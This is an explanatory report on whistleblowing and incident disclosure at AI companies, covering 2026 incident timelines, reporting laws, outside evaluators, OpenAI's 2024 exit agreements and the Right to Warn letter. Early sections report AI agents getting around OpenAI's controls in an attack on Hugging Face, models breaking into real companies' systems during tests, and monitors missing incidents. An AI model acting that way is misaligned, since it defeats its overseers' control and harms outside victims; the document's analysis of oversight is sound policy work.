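Of the 97 days in the Medicare case, up to 54 passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the incident, another 29 before the company emailed Services Australia, and 14 more before the prime minister spoke publicly. A whistleblower could have made the incident public about 43 days sooner, or slightly more if some staff knew before it was recorded. Google knew about its incident from late July, so a whistleblower there could have revealed it around seven weeks sooner.

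Nobody at Anthropic knew what had happened until 23 July, so even the strongest whistleblower protections could have shortened the delay of more than three months by only about a week. Better monitoring would have helped far more.

This complicates the argument that staff see danger first, because a company's computers may hold evidence that no human has read. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which record what its models did in each run. Software selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely. As AI does more of a company's work, the number of records will grow much faster than the number of staff who could read them.

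An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of the agents' disallowed behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July were unaware of these signs and their significance. A timely warning to those leaders might have prevented the attack.

But it isn't clear that whistleblower protection would have changed the outcome. OpenAI describes a failure to pass information along and doesn't mention anyone being afraid to speak. The team may not have realised that what it knew was a warning. The obvious remedy would have been for teams to share odd results routinely. However, OpenAI has an interest in blaming poor communication, and any staff who were afraid to push the issue might give a different account.

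Earlier publication would not always have been better, either. If someone at OpenAI had gone to a newspaper on 12 August, they would have revealed a weakness in a government website before its owner could fix it. Services Australia needed the information immediately, but the public could have waited a few weeks. The 29 days OpenAI took to email the agency are therefore harder to excuse than the 14 days that followed.

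### Reports that the law requires

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, so reports from employees matter less than they otherwise would. These laws, which METR summarised in July 2026, also protect some employees who report problems.

Under California's 2025 law, developers of frontier models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. METR lists what counts:

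- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- harm from one of the catastrophic risks that the law covers
- death or injury following unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls

Much of what happened in 2026 may fall outside this list. Nobody died or was hurt in Anthropic's four cases, and the company found no attempt by the models to evade oversight. If that finding is right, Anthropic probably had no duty to report the cases. The Hugging Face case is more likely to be covered because OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, though lawyers could dispute whether they did so deceptively.

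The reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If the law covered the Medicare case and OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to an office in California with no responsibility for Australian websites.

Large developers send the same office quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries are the closest thing in American law to a regular look inside the companies. An official could in principle learn from them about a dangerous model that no customer had used. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and Kwon and Casper's complaint about the missing test data applies here too. Anthropic's July account of its incidents was sincere but still had to be corrected after people studied the data properly.

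The public sees very little of this. The California statute exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from public records requests. From 2027, the Office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, combined information on incidents. Outsiders might learn that there were nine critical incidents in a year, for example, but not which companies were responsible.

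New York and Illinois will have similar rules from January 2027, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days for reporting most critical incidents. Reports will go to state bodies there too.

The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI sets out how to comply. Signatories must tell the European AI Office about a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and then a final report that analyzes the root cause. Three-quarters of the public disclosures in Manifold's count did not fully explain the root cause.

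So the AI Office should learn much more than the public does. But METR lists no duty to publish the incident reports, and the rules may not cover all internal systems. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. A company in that position could argue that the prototype's behaviour was outside the AI Office's authority, though OpenAI would have had trouble arguing this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack.

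These duties replace an employee's warning only if the company recognises the incident, decides that the duties cover it and describes it honestly. If a company deliberately failed at any of these steps, the state would probably need an employee to report it.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could in theory check all this without relying on an employee to come forward, and the 2026 cases give that idea some support. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed its January incident. Staff found the records in August while assembling files for METR, so preparing for outside review exposed the incident before METR had found anything itself.

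METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. During those weeks, employees can take concerns to someone independent with the company's written permission, which is much better than having to choose between a manager and a journalist. But the arrangement depends on the company's goodwill, and OpenAI's staff may doubt their own employer's goodwill after Tomek Korbak's disputed dismissal, which the Associated Press (2026) reported.

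Some of this work is public. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a report on the Hugging Face attack on the same day as OpenAI's. But OpenAI brought them in after the attack, so everyone already knew there was something to investigate.

Routine evaluation is meant to catch problems earlier. The European code says companies should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days of access before release. The findings go into a report for the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A company can skip the outside evaluator if the new model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer.

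Starting in 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit by an independent firm. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own published procedures, so a company with a dangerous model could still pass.

Irregular's role in the year's events is a reason to be cautious about relying on evaluators. It built the tests in which Anthropic's and Google's models reached real companies, and it didn't notice for months. An evaluator that runs tests for a company can cause incidents as well as detect them, and it has a financial interest in keeping that company as a customer.

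### Incidents that nobody has counted

All of this evidence comes from incidents that became public. Those that stayed secret may have been quite different, and a whistleblower would have been most useful in those cases.

Nearly all the dated cases involve a model getting into someone else's systems. That kind of incident leaves traces outside the company and creates a victim whom the company has to notify, while a failed safety test does neither. If a model turned out to be good at helping with biological weapons, or at deceiving the people testing it, there would be no break-in to detect. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of this type in the table, and the public learned about it from a newspaper.

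The measured lags are probably too short as well. Suppose ten incidents happen in January, and five become public after one month and five after two years. Someone counting in December would find only the first five, with an average lag of one month, while the average for all ten is over a year. Manifold's median of 70 days has the same bias because its list can't include incidents that are still secret.

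Statisticians can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many cases both missed. If two independent searches find *a* and *b* cases, and *c* of those are in both, the total is roughly *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its much larger second search found the same three plus one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean the searches missed none. But the formula works only if the searches don't tend to miss the same cases, and Anthropic used Claude for both. The company also found that one kind of automated monitor it had tested would have missed the incident that worried it most.

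Nobody can do even this much for the industry as a whole. It would take two separate lists of cases, such as one from regulators and one from the press, and a way to match cases between them. California's anonymised totals won't allow that matching.

What employees did is similarly hard to count. A confidential report to an official might never become public if it worked, and a company that disclosed an incident because it expected staff to leak it would get credit for being open. Google decided to stay quiet, but its silence lasted less than two months. If other companies concluded from this that such stories come out anyway, the possibility of a leak may have prompted some of the disclosures in the table without any employee speaking out.

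## How OpenAI's exit agreements kept former employees silent

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees they could lose their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, unless they signed a contract that banned them from disparaging the company and from discussing the ban.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the practice on 17 May 2024. Five days later, she published some of the documents behind it in a second article for Vox.

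### Units that only OpenAI could turn into cash

OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which gave them a claim on future profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed a holding company that handled this equity. Under the standard schedule, a quarter of a new grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest monthly over the next three years.

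OpenAI warned holders of vested units on the first page of the agreement that there might never be any profit to share. Holders couldn't sell their units without the company's consent, and in practice they had to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy units from current and former staff. OpenAI set the date, price and size of each tender offer and chose who could take part.

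A former Google employee can sell her shares on the stock market the day she leaves. At OpenAI, she might have had to wait years for a chance to sell, and the company could have excluded her from the sale.

### What departing employees had to sign

Under the 2023 agreement, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or their units would fall to zero. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, so a new employee reading the agreement would have had little reason to worry. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and the version OpenAI sent to departing employees contained much more.

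The exit letter and General Release that OpenAI (2024) used repeated the 60-day rule, but the release itself became void unless the employee signed within seven days. In return for signing, employees kept the units that had already vested and got nothing else. They made several promises:

- They gave up any claims against OpenAI over past events, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed.
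- They would keep the company's information confidential, including its policies, staffing and "philosophies", unless the chief operating officer agreed otherwise in writing.
- They would not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers, its directors or its investors "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- They would never reveal the terms of the release, except to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant or immediate family. If a spouse told someone else, the employee was liable.
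- They would take disputes to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

If an employee broke these promises after signing, OpenAI could claim damages and take back the units, so the employee's equity was still at risk.

In her first article, Piper wrote that the agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). She was right about the length, because the clause had no end date. Its wording was a little narrower than a ban on all criticism, since a careful technical objection might not be "calculated to harm" anyone's reputation, but few people with a week to decide would risk their savings on that distinction.

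Piper also reported that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had left happily or because they were afraid to speak, and those who were afraid couldn't safely say so.

The release allowed employees to give information to state and federal agencies, so those who knew of fraud or discrimination could still report it, though they gave up any money they might recover as a result. But an employee who thought a model was too dangerous to deploy had no obvious agency to tell, and signing made it risky to go public instead.

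### How OpenAI dealt with people who hesitated

Some departing employees asked for more time to find a lawyer. In emails that Vox reviewed, an OpenAI representative told one of them that the company required a signature within seven days. Another was told, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity." Most people gave in and signed.

After one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and sent new documents warning that he would be shut out of future tender offers if he didn't sign. The company could then have said truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity, even though he would have been left with units that he couldn't sell and that might never pay out.

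The 2023 agreement gave OpenAI other powers that worried people. Once employees had left, the company could buy them out at fair market value whenever it liked. Anyone it bought out early would miss later growth, and the company's value was rising quickly. OpenAI could also reduce a person's units to zero after removing them on certain grounds. This power was narrower than Piper described, since it didn't cover everyone the company dismissed, but the grounds included a good-faith judgement that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. OpenAI could plausibly make that judgement about a prominent critic.

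Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, signed his exit agreement about a year before the story broke. He did so "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", he wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder. But another signatory, commenting on the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, said it had probably never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back their equity. They had assumed that a strict reading of the non-disparagement clause was too absurd to be what the company meant.

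### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In a New York Times report reprinted by the NZ Herald, he put his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million. Nobody could know the exact value because the units were in a private company.

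In a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c, he wrote that the equity would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up. At that ratio, if the units were worth $1.7 million, giving them up reduced the family's wealth from about $2 million to about $300,000. TIME's higher figure would leave them with roughly $350,000.

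Kokotajlo was ready to give up most of what his family owned so that he could still criticise OpenAI. He didn't yet know what he would say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention".

Exit agreements are particularly effective because departing employees don't know whether they will ever want to criticise the company in public. Suppose an employee thinks there is a one in five chance that she will. Giving up $1.7 million to keep that option makes sense only if she would value speaking at $8.5 million or more. The most important reason to speak might also be something that happens years after she leaves and that she learns about from former colleagues or the news.

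The confidentiality agreement Kokotajlo had signed when he joined still bound him after he refused to sign the release, so he couldn't reveal everything he knew. But he kept the right to express opinions. In June, for example, he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI. Anyone who had signed the release would have taken a risk by saying that.

A commenter in simeon_c's thread asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. The question is reasonable, since $1.7 million would pay several safety researchers for some years. Another commenter replied that somebody bound by a secret non-disparagement agreement shouldn't hold a leading position in AI safety, and that Kokotajlo's work in such a position would be worth more than the money. Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

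According to The Decoder, Kokotajlo helped expose the clauses by telling Vox about them. Once they became public, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo had expected to lose most of his wealth by refusing to sign, but this promise covered him too.

### What OpenAI's executives knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, the day after the first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if people refused to sign. He said he hadn't known that the exit documents contained a provision allowing this, and that he should have. He also said the team had already been correcting the paperwork for about a month, and invited any worried former employee who had signed to contact him.

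The documents made Altman's claim that he hadn't known harder to accept. His signature appears three times on the 2023 agreement containing the 60-day rule, partly because OpenAI also signed on behalf of the unit holders. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that the documents suggested he did know.

This is plausible, but a signature doesn't prove it. The agreement is more than 50 pages long, and the 60-day rule is one paragraph in a long section on transfers and withdrawals. Chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers wrote. He may have known about the rule, forgotten it or never read it, but none of these reflects well on someone who set the terms for hundreds of people's savings.

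The case against other executives is stronger. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the exit letter. The short letter states in one plain sentence that people with vested units must sign a release to keep them. Kwon admitted to staff that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had caught it about a month before the article, and he accepted responsibility for the delay. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release containing the non-disparagement clause.

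### Releasing former staff

On 22 May, the day Piper published the documents, OpenAI told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would also release former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. It wrote to former employees the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the change covered most of them. CNBC reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing clauses against recruiting its staff.

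One former employee, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, noticed that OpenAI's release message lifted the ban on criticism but seemed to leave in place the ban on mentioning that it existed. The person kept quiet until the company's human resources department gave them permission to talk. They admitted they might have been unusually cautious, but cautious people are the ones such a clause is likely to silence. Anyone who didn't think to ask may have stayed silent for longer.

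The larger uncertainty was whether former employees could take part in tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that they had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change, but it didn't say whether everyone would be allowed to sell. In late May, a former employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude people from a sale or force them to sell their units, and if so, when. He told OpenAI that he and others could not feel safe from retaliation until they knew, according to CNBC.

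CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that by 11 June OpenAI was planning yearly stock sales but would still decide who took part. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to give former employees the same terms as current ones, according to TenderOffer.co's *OpenAI changes secondary stock sale rules, treats ex-staffers equally* (2024), a short summary of further CNBC reporting.

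The next large sale was somewhat reassuring because it included former employees. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock from about 400 current and former employees. Only those who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell. Split equally, the full amount would have come to $4 million each. OpenAI's valuation had roughly doubled since the dispute, to $157 billion, so a critic excluded from a sale would have lost even more than in May.

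In practice, former employees could therefore sell their equity. But equal treatment was a policy, which OpenAI could change before the next sale. A contract that removed OpenAI's power to choose who could sell would have better protected a former employee thinking of criticising the company.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, alleging "systemic violations" of Rule 21F-17(a) in the company's agreements. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such communication.

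A letter to Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Representative Lori Trahan quotes the main allegations. According to the Office of Senator Warren (2024), the whistleblowers made four complaints about the agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
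- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to waive payments that Congress intended as an incentive to report.

The exit release that Vox published supports some of these allegations more than others. It stated that nothing in it prevented an employee from giving information to a federal agency, which answers the complaints about exceptions and consent fairly well. But the whistleblowers' complaints were about OpenAI's agreements generally, and other documents may have had no such exception. The release also required employees to notify OpenAI if a court or agency ordered them to disclose something, which could discourage nervous employees from cooperating.

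The complaint about payments looks stronger. The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case, and the release made employees give up money from government investigations. The wording is ambiguous enough that OpenAI could have argued the waiver covered only money recovered from the company, while SEC awards come from a separate fund. OpenAI couldn't assume that the rule applied only to publicly traded companies, because in September 2023 the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees waive whistleblower awards.

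Even complete success would have helped only some employees, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. The rule would have protected a researcher who reported that OpenAI had lied to investors about a failed safety test, but probably not one who reported only that the company had released the model anyway.

The SEC usually keeps an investigation confidential unless it brings a case, so outsiders can't easily judge how it handles a complaint like this. The whistleblowers wanted enforcement even if OpenAI was already reforming, because other AI companies would otherwise learn that a firm faces few consequences for imposing a "code of silence".

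### Letters from Congress

Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, wrote to Altman on 22 July. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. In May the company had released only a majority, so either it had since released the rest or Kwon was describing the same release more loosely. He also said that the employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency. Staff had been able to use an anonymous "Integrity Line" since March to raise concerns about safety or breaches of the law.

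On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, who would introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following year, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Warren and Trahan wrote a week later, asking how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the handbook allowed something that an employee's contract forbade.

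The last question matters because a company can usually rewrite a handbook more easily than a signed contract. A cautious employee who had read both would follow the stricter one. Warren and Trahan also asked for the messages OpenAI had sent to former staff in May and July, and gave the company until 22 August to answer.

### Similar clauses at other AI companies

Non-disparagement agreements are common, but companies usually offer something new in exchange. A commenter in simeon_c's thread said that companies normally offer extra severance pay for signing. An employee who refuses loses only the extra pay, not equity she has already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Piper said at the time that the other leading AI companies had no similar policy.

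Anthropic had used milder non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never linked the terms to vested equity and had been removing them since June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

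This difference mattered because nobody at Anthropic stood to lose equity they had earned. But McCandlish regretted that some agreements had left people unsure whether they could mention the agreements at all. So both companies had former employees who might have been silent for reasons outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic began removing its terms only after the scandal at OpenAI, so Piper's reporting may well have changed practice at Anthropic too, though she hadn't written about it.

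### Why the threat worked, and what ended it

The non-disparagement clauses may never have been enforceable. According to a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one signatory later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI had offered people only what they already owned in return for signing, and the documents they had agreed to when they joined mentioned a release of claims but no ban on criticism.

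An unenforceable clause can still frighten people. Suppose a former employee has $1.7 million in vested units and her lawyer is 90% sure that OpenAI couldn't take them. Speaking out would still carry an expected loss of $170,000, before any legal fees, and she would gain nothing personally. Most people in that position would keep quiet. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested units. It may never have intended to, but it would also have had little occasion to if nearly everybody signed.

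OpenAI abandoned the clauses within six days of Piper's first article. The complaint to the SEC came 39 days after the company wrote to its former staff, and the first of the senators' letters came three weeks after that. Altman's claim that a correction was already under way may be true, since Kwon gave the same account. But on 18 May Altman offered help only to former employees who contacted him, and the company promised a general release only on the day the documents were published. The law may still have influenced the decision, since OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew that the company might lose if it tried to enforce the clauses in court.

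But publicity is an unreliable substitute for legal protection. In this case it depended on former employees leaking documents and on at least one being willing to lose most of his wealth. The story also caused an uproar inside OpenAI because current staff could see that the same clauses threatened their own equity. Someone who revealed a failed safety test might find fewer allies there, since delaying a model could reduce the value of everyone's equity.

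## The four demands of the 2024 letter and what companies changed

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to release former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for four commitments, on criticism, anonymous reporting, open discussion and the release of confidential information to the public. Since then, the leading companies have made substantial progress on criticism and some on anonymous reporting, but almost none on public disclosure.

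### Who signed, and what they argued

Five current and eight former employees of AI companies signed the letter, seven by name and six anonymously. Press counts differ, so these figures come from the letter itself. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI: five named former employees, two anonymous former employees and four anonymous current employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Nanda had also worked at Anthropic, so it is easy to count three companies instead of two. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter but were not signatories.

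The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter all did so anonymously. This is weak evidence about how safe the staff felt, since four people are a tiny part of the company, but it fits the letter's claim that some signatories feared retaliation.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* starts from risks that AI companies had themselves acknowledged, including human extinction. Its references include, for example, OpenAI's promise to operate as if the risks were existential. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that no special form of corporate governance is enough to change this. In their view, employees therefore had to act as the check, but their contracts prevented them from speaking out, and ordinary whistleblower law did not cover dangers that broke no law.

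This legal gap is narrower than it may sound. LawAI, a legal research group, points out that California already protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. So when the letter came out, an engineer in San Francisco had some protection if she reported what she thought was a breach of the law, but not if she warned that her employer was about to do something lawful but disastrous.

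The letter doesn't describe any specific dangerous system or incident. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed to this omission in its headline and linked the letter to a pattern at other technology companies, where executives back a safety team, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and break up the team after its members complain. The signatories could answer that their confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving examples. That may be true, but without examples readers couldn't tell whether the signatories knew something terrible or were generally uneasy. The case for the four demands doesn't depend on which was true, because the demands are meant to let such people explain themselves.

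### No contracts against criticism

The signatories asked companies not to enter into or enforce any agreement that forbids risk-related criticism. The demand not to enforce such agreements covers contracts that people had already signed. The signatories also asked companies not to punish such criticism by interfering with a vested economic benefit, which would rule out threats like OpenAI's against former employees' equity.

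This demand is narrow. A company could still pay a departing manager not to insult her old boss. It could also enforce her confidentiality agreement, so she could call the company reckless but not reveal the test that convinced her.

A company can reasonably argue that a promise not to criticise it is often a fair trade. An employer that settles a dispute pays partly to avoid criticism, and will offer less without that promise. Former employees also go to work for competitors, where they could pass off a commercial attack as a safety concern. But the people endangered by a reckless launch aren't parties to the settlement, and nobody pays them for the employee's silence. If the promise excluded risk, the company could still pay for silence about everything else, and could still sue over false statements that damaged it.

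By their own accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic had both given up these non-disparagement clauses by the end of July 2024. Meta still uses them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against a former director who had written a memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty each time she promotes the book or disparages the company. Her dispute is about her time at Facebook, not AI risk, so Meta could accept the letter's demand and still pursue her. But an AI researcher at Meta who has signed a similar clause will probably still worry about being penalized for speaking out.

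### An anonymous process that reaches three recipients

The signatories wanted an anonymous process through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A board can stop a launch, a regulator may be able to investigate, and independent experts can judge whether a concern makes sense.

They also wanted the process to be "verifiably" anonymous, meaning that an employee could check that nobody could identify her instead of taking the company's word for it. A form that opens only on a company laptop would fail this test, even if the company sincerely promised not to look.

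Anonymity protects a whistleblower less when few people knew the information she reported. If eight people saw a failed test, any report describing it narrows the suspects to those eight, and the one who argued against the launch is the obvious candidate. Anonymous reports are also harder to assess because the investigator doesn't know how expert the source is. The investigator can ask follow-up questions through software that hides the source's identity, but this doesn't increase the number of suspects. Letting former employees report too adds some suspects, but an employee on a small team would still need protection in case her managers guessed correctly.

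Companies might also object to handing secrets to an independent organisation. This objection seems easier to address, since they already give confidential information to auditors and outside evaluators under contract.

### Open criticism, with trade secrets protected

The signatories asked companies to support a culture of open criticism. This would let current and former employees raise concerns about risks with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property were "appropriately protected".

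This demand is meant to protect someone like a researcher who wants to post, under her own name, that her company's published argument for the safety of its newest model is weak. She would cite only public documents and reveal no secrets, and she may not be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, but she holds back because she worries about her next performance review.

The main drawback of open criticism is that it might make people less frank in private. If managers expect their launch meetings to be discussed online, they will hold smaller meetings, and fewer employees will know enough to warn anybody. This is a good reason to keep colleagues' remarks in meetings confidential, which the letter's wording arguably allows, but a much weaker reason to stop the researcher from giving her own opinion of public evidence.

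A bigger problem with the demand is that the signatories didn't say who decides what counts as appropriate protection for trade secrets. A company could call a failed safety test a trade secret because its competitors would want to know about it. Employees could then discuss only what the public already knew about the danger.

### Going public with confidential information

The most contested demand is that companies shouldn't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories added the conditions that people reveal no more than necessary and first use an adequate anonymous process if the company has one.

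The signatories wanted to be able to publish their concerns only if a company's internal process failed, which is narrower than a general right to leak. A company that built a good process could expect its staff to use it, but could never rule out publication entirely, because the signatories agreed to use the process only "initially".

OpenAI (2026) gives the usual reason for refusing, which is that raising concerns is different from revealing trade secrets. The company says its technology matters to American national security, so it still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

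Often an employee can describe a danger without revealing anything useful to a spy. But sceptical outsiders will want proof, which might have to include the questions that produced the dangerous answers to be convincing. A frightened employee working alone is badly placed to decide how much to include. This is a better argument for giving her expert help before she publishes than for punishing her however careful she is.

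Some employees will also be wrong, and they can't take back what they publish. Suppose 200 people see a result that looks alarming but is harmless, and each independently has a 1% chance of misreading it and going to a newspaper. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 87%. The chance of a true warning is the same when 200 people know of a real danger and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it.

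Requiring people to use an internal process first reduces this problem. If the process corrects nine in ten of those who have misread the result, each person's chance of publishing falls to 0.1% and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 18%. The process might also talk people out of correct concerns. If it wrongly reassured half of the people who would have spoken about a real danger, the chance of a true warning would fall from 87% to about 63%. That looks like a good trade. But a company that used the process to wear people down might discourage nine in ten of them, whether they were right or wrong, and the chance of a true warning would then also fall to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the signatories insisted on an *adequate* process before they would give up going straight to the public.

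The letter didn't define "adequate" or say who decides when a process has failed. Suppose the tester reports the pathogen result on Monday, and on Thursday, the day before launch, the company replies that the right people have considered it. She thinks the process has failed, but the company thinks it worked and she lost the argument.

This difficulty isn't fatal, because European law already has an answer to it. The appendix for EU staff in the policy published by OpenAI (2026) explains that the law may protect people who go public in three situations:

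- They have reported the concern to the company or an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit.
- They reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
- They reasonably believe that going to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that somebody might hide or destroy the evidence.

It is much easier to judge whether a deadline has passed than whether a process has "failed". An OpenAI researcher in Dublin may therefore have a defence that the company's policy doesn't offer her colleague in San Francisco. The main part of the policy, which applies everywhere, lists media leaks as misconduct that staff should report, with no exception for evidence of danger.

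Companies that accepted the demand might tell fewer employees about dangerous results, since each informed employee would be a greater risk to them. The signatories didn't address this objection, and it's hard to answer fully. Companies already restrict information to guard against spies, and someone determined to publish will do so whatever the company promises. But the promise is meant to encourage hesitant employees, and a company that expected it to work would have a reason to keep those employees uninformed.

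Whistleblowers' past behavior suggests that the signatories' order of steps is realistic. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, has collected case studies of whistleblowing in AI and the wider technology industry. In most of them, people raised their concerns internally first, and usually went outside only after that failed. Such a collection exaggerates how often internal reporting fails, because a concern that managers quietly fixed would probably never become a case study.

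### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI set up its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, before the letter. The company now says the hotline began in April 2024, though its chief strategy officer had told senators it began in March. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns, a three-page document. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described the policy as general, with few specific guarantees, and questioned how much of it was public relations.

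In January 2026 OpenAI replaced it with a much better 13-page version, which covers employees, interns, agents and contractors. Staff may report to any outside authority, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling the company first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief, so the promise covers honest mistakes.

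The policy divides reports into two kinds, which OpenAI handles very differently. One kind, "misconduct," means breaking the law or company policy, or creating a health or safety risk in the workplace. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, assigns an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those about retaliation, it may check on the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

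An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. This includes dangers that break no law, as the letter's signatories had wanted. The compliance team reviews the concern with experts. It may pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee, or it may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. In this part of the policy, OpenAI sets none of the deadlines it sets for misconduct reports and promises only that the compliance team will tell the person who raised the concern when the review is over.

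The review is meant to establish whether the right decision makers had enough information. That would help if a warning had never got above a lower level, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face. It would do little for the tester with the pathogen result, whose managers know everything she knows and have decided to launch anyway. The compliance team could review her concern perfectly and still conclude that the right people had made a business decision.

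AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived, so it's unclear how much difference the critique made. The policy still has no appeal process and doesn't make clear how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives.

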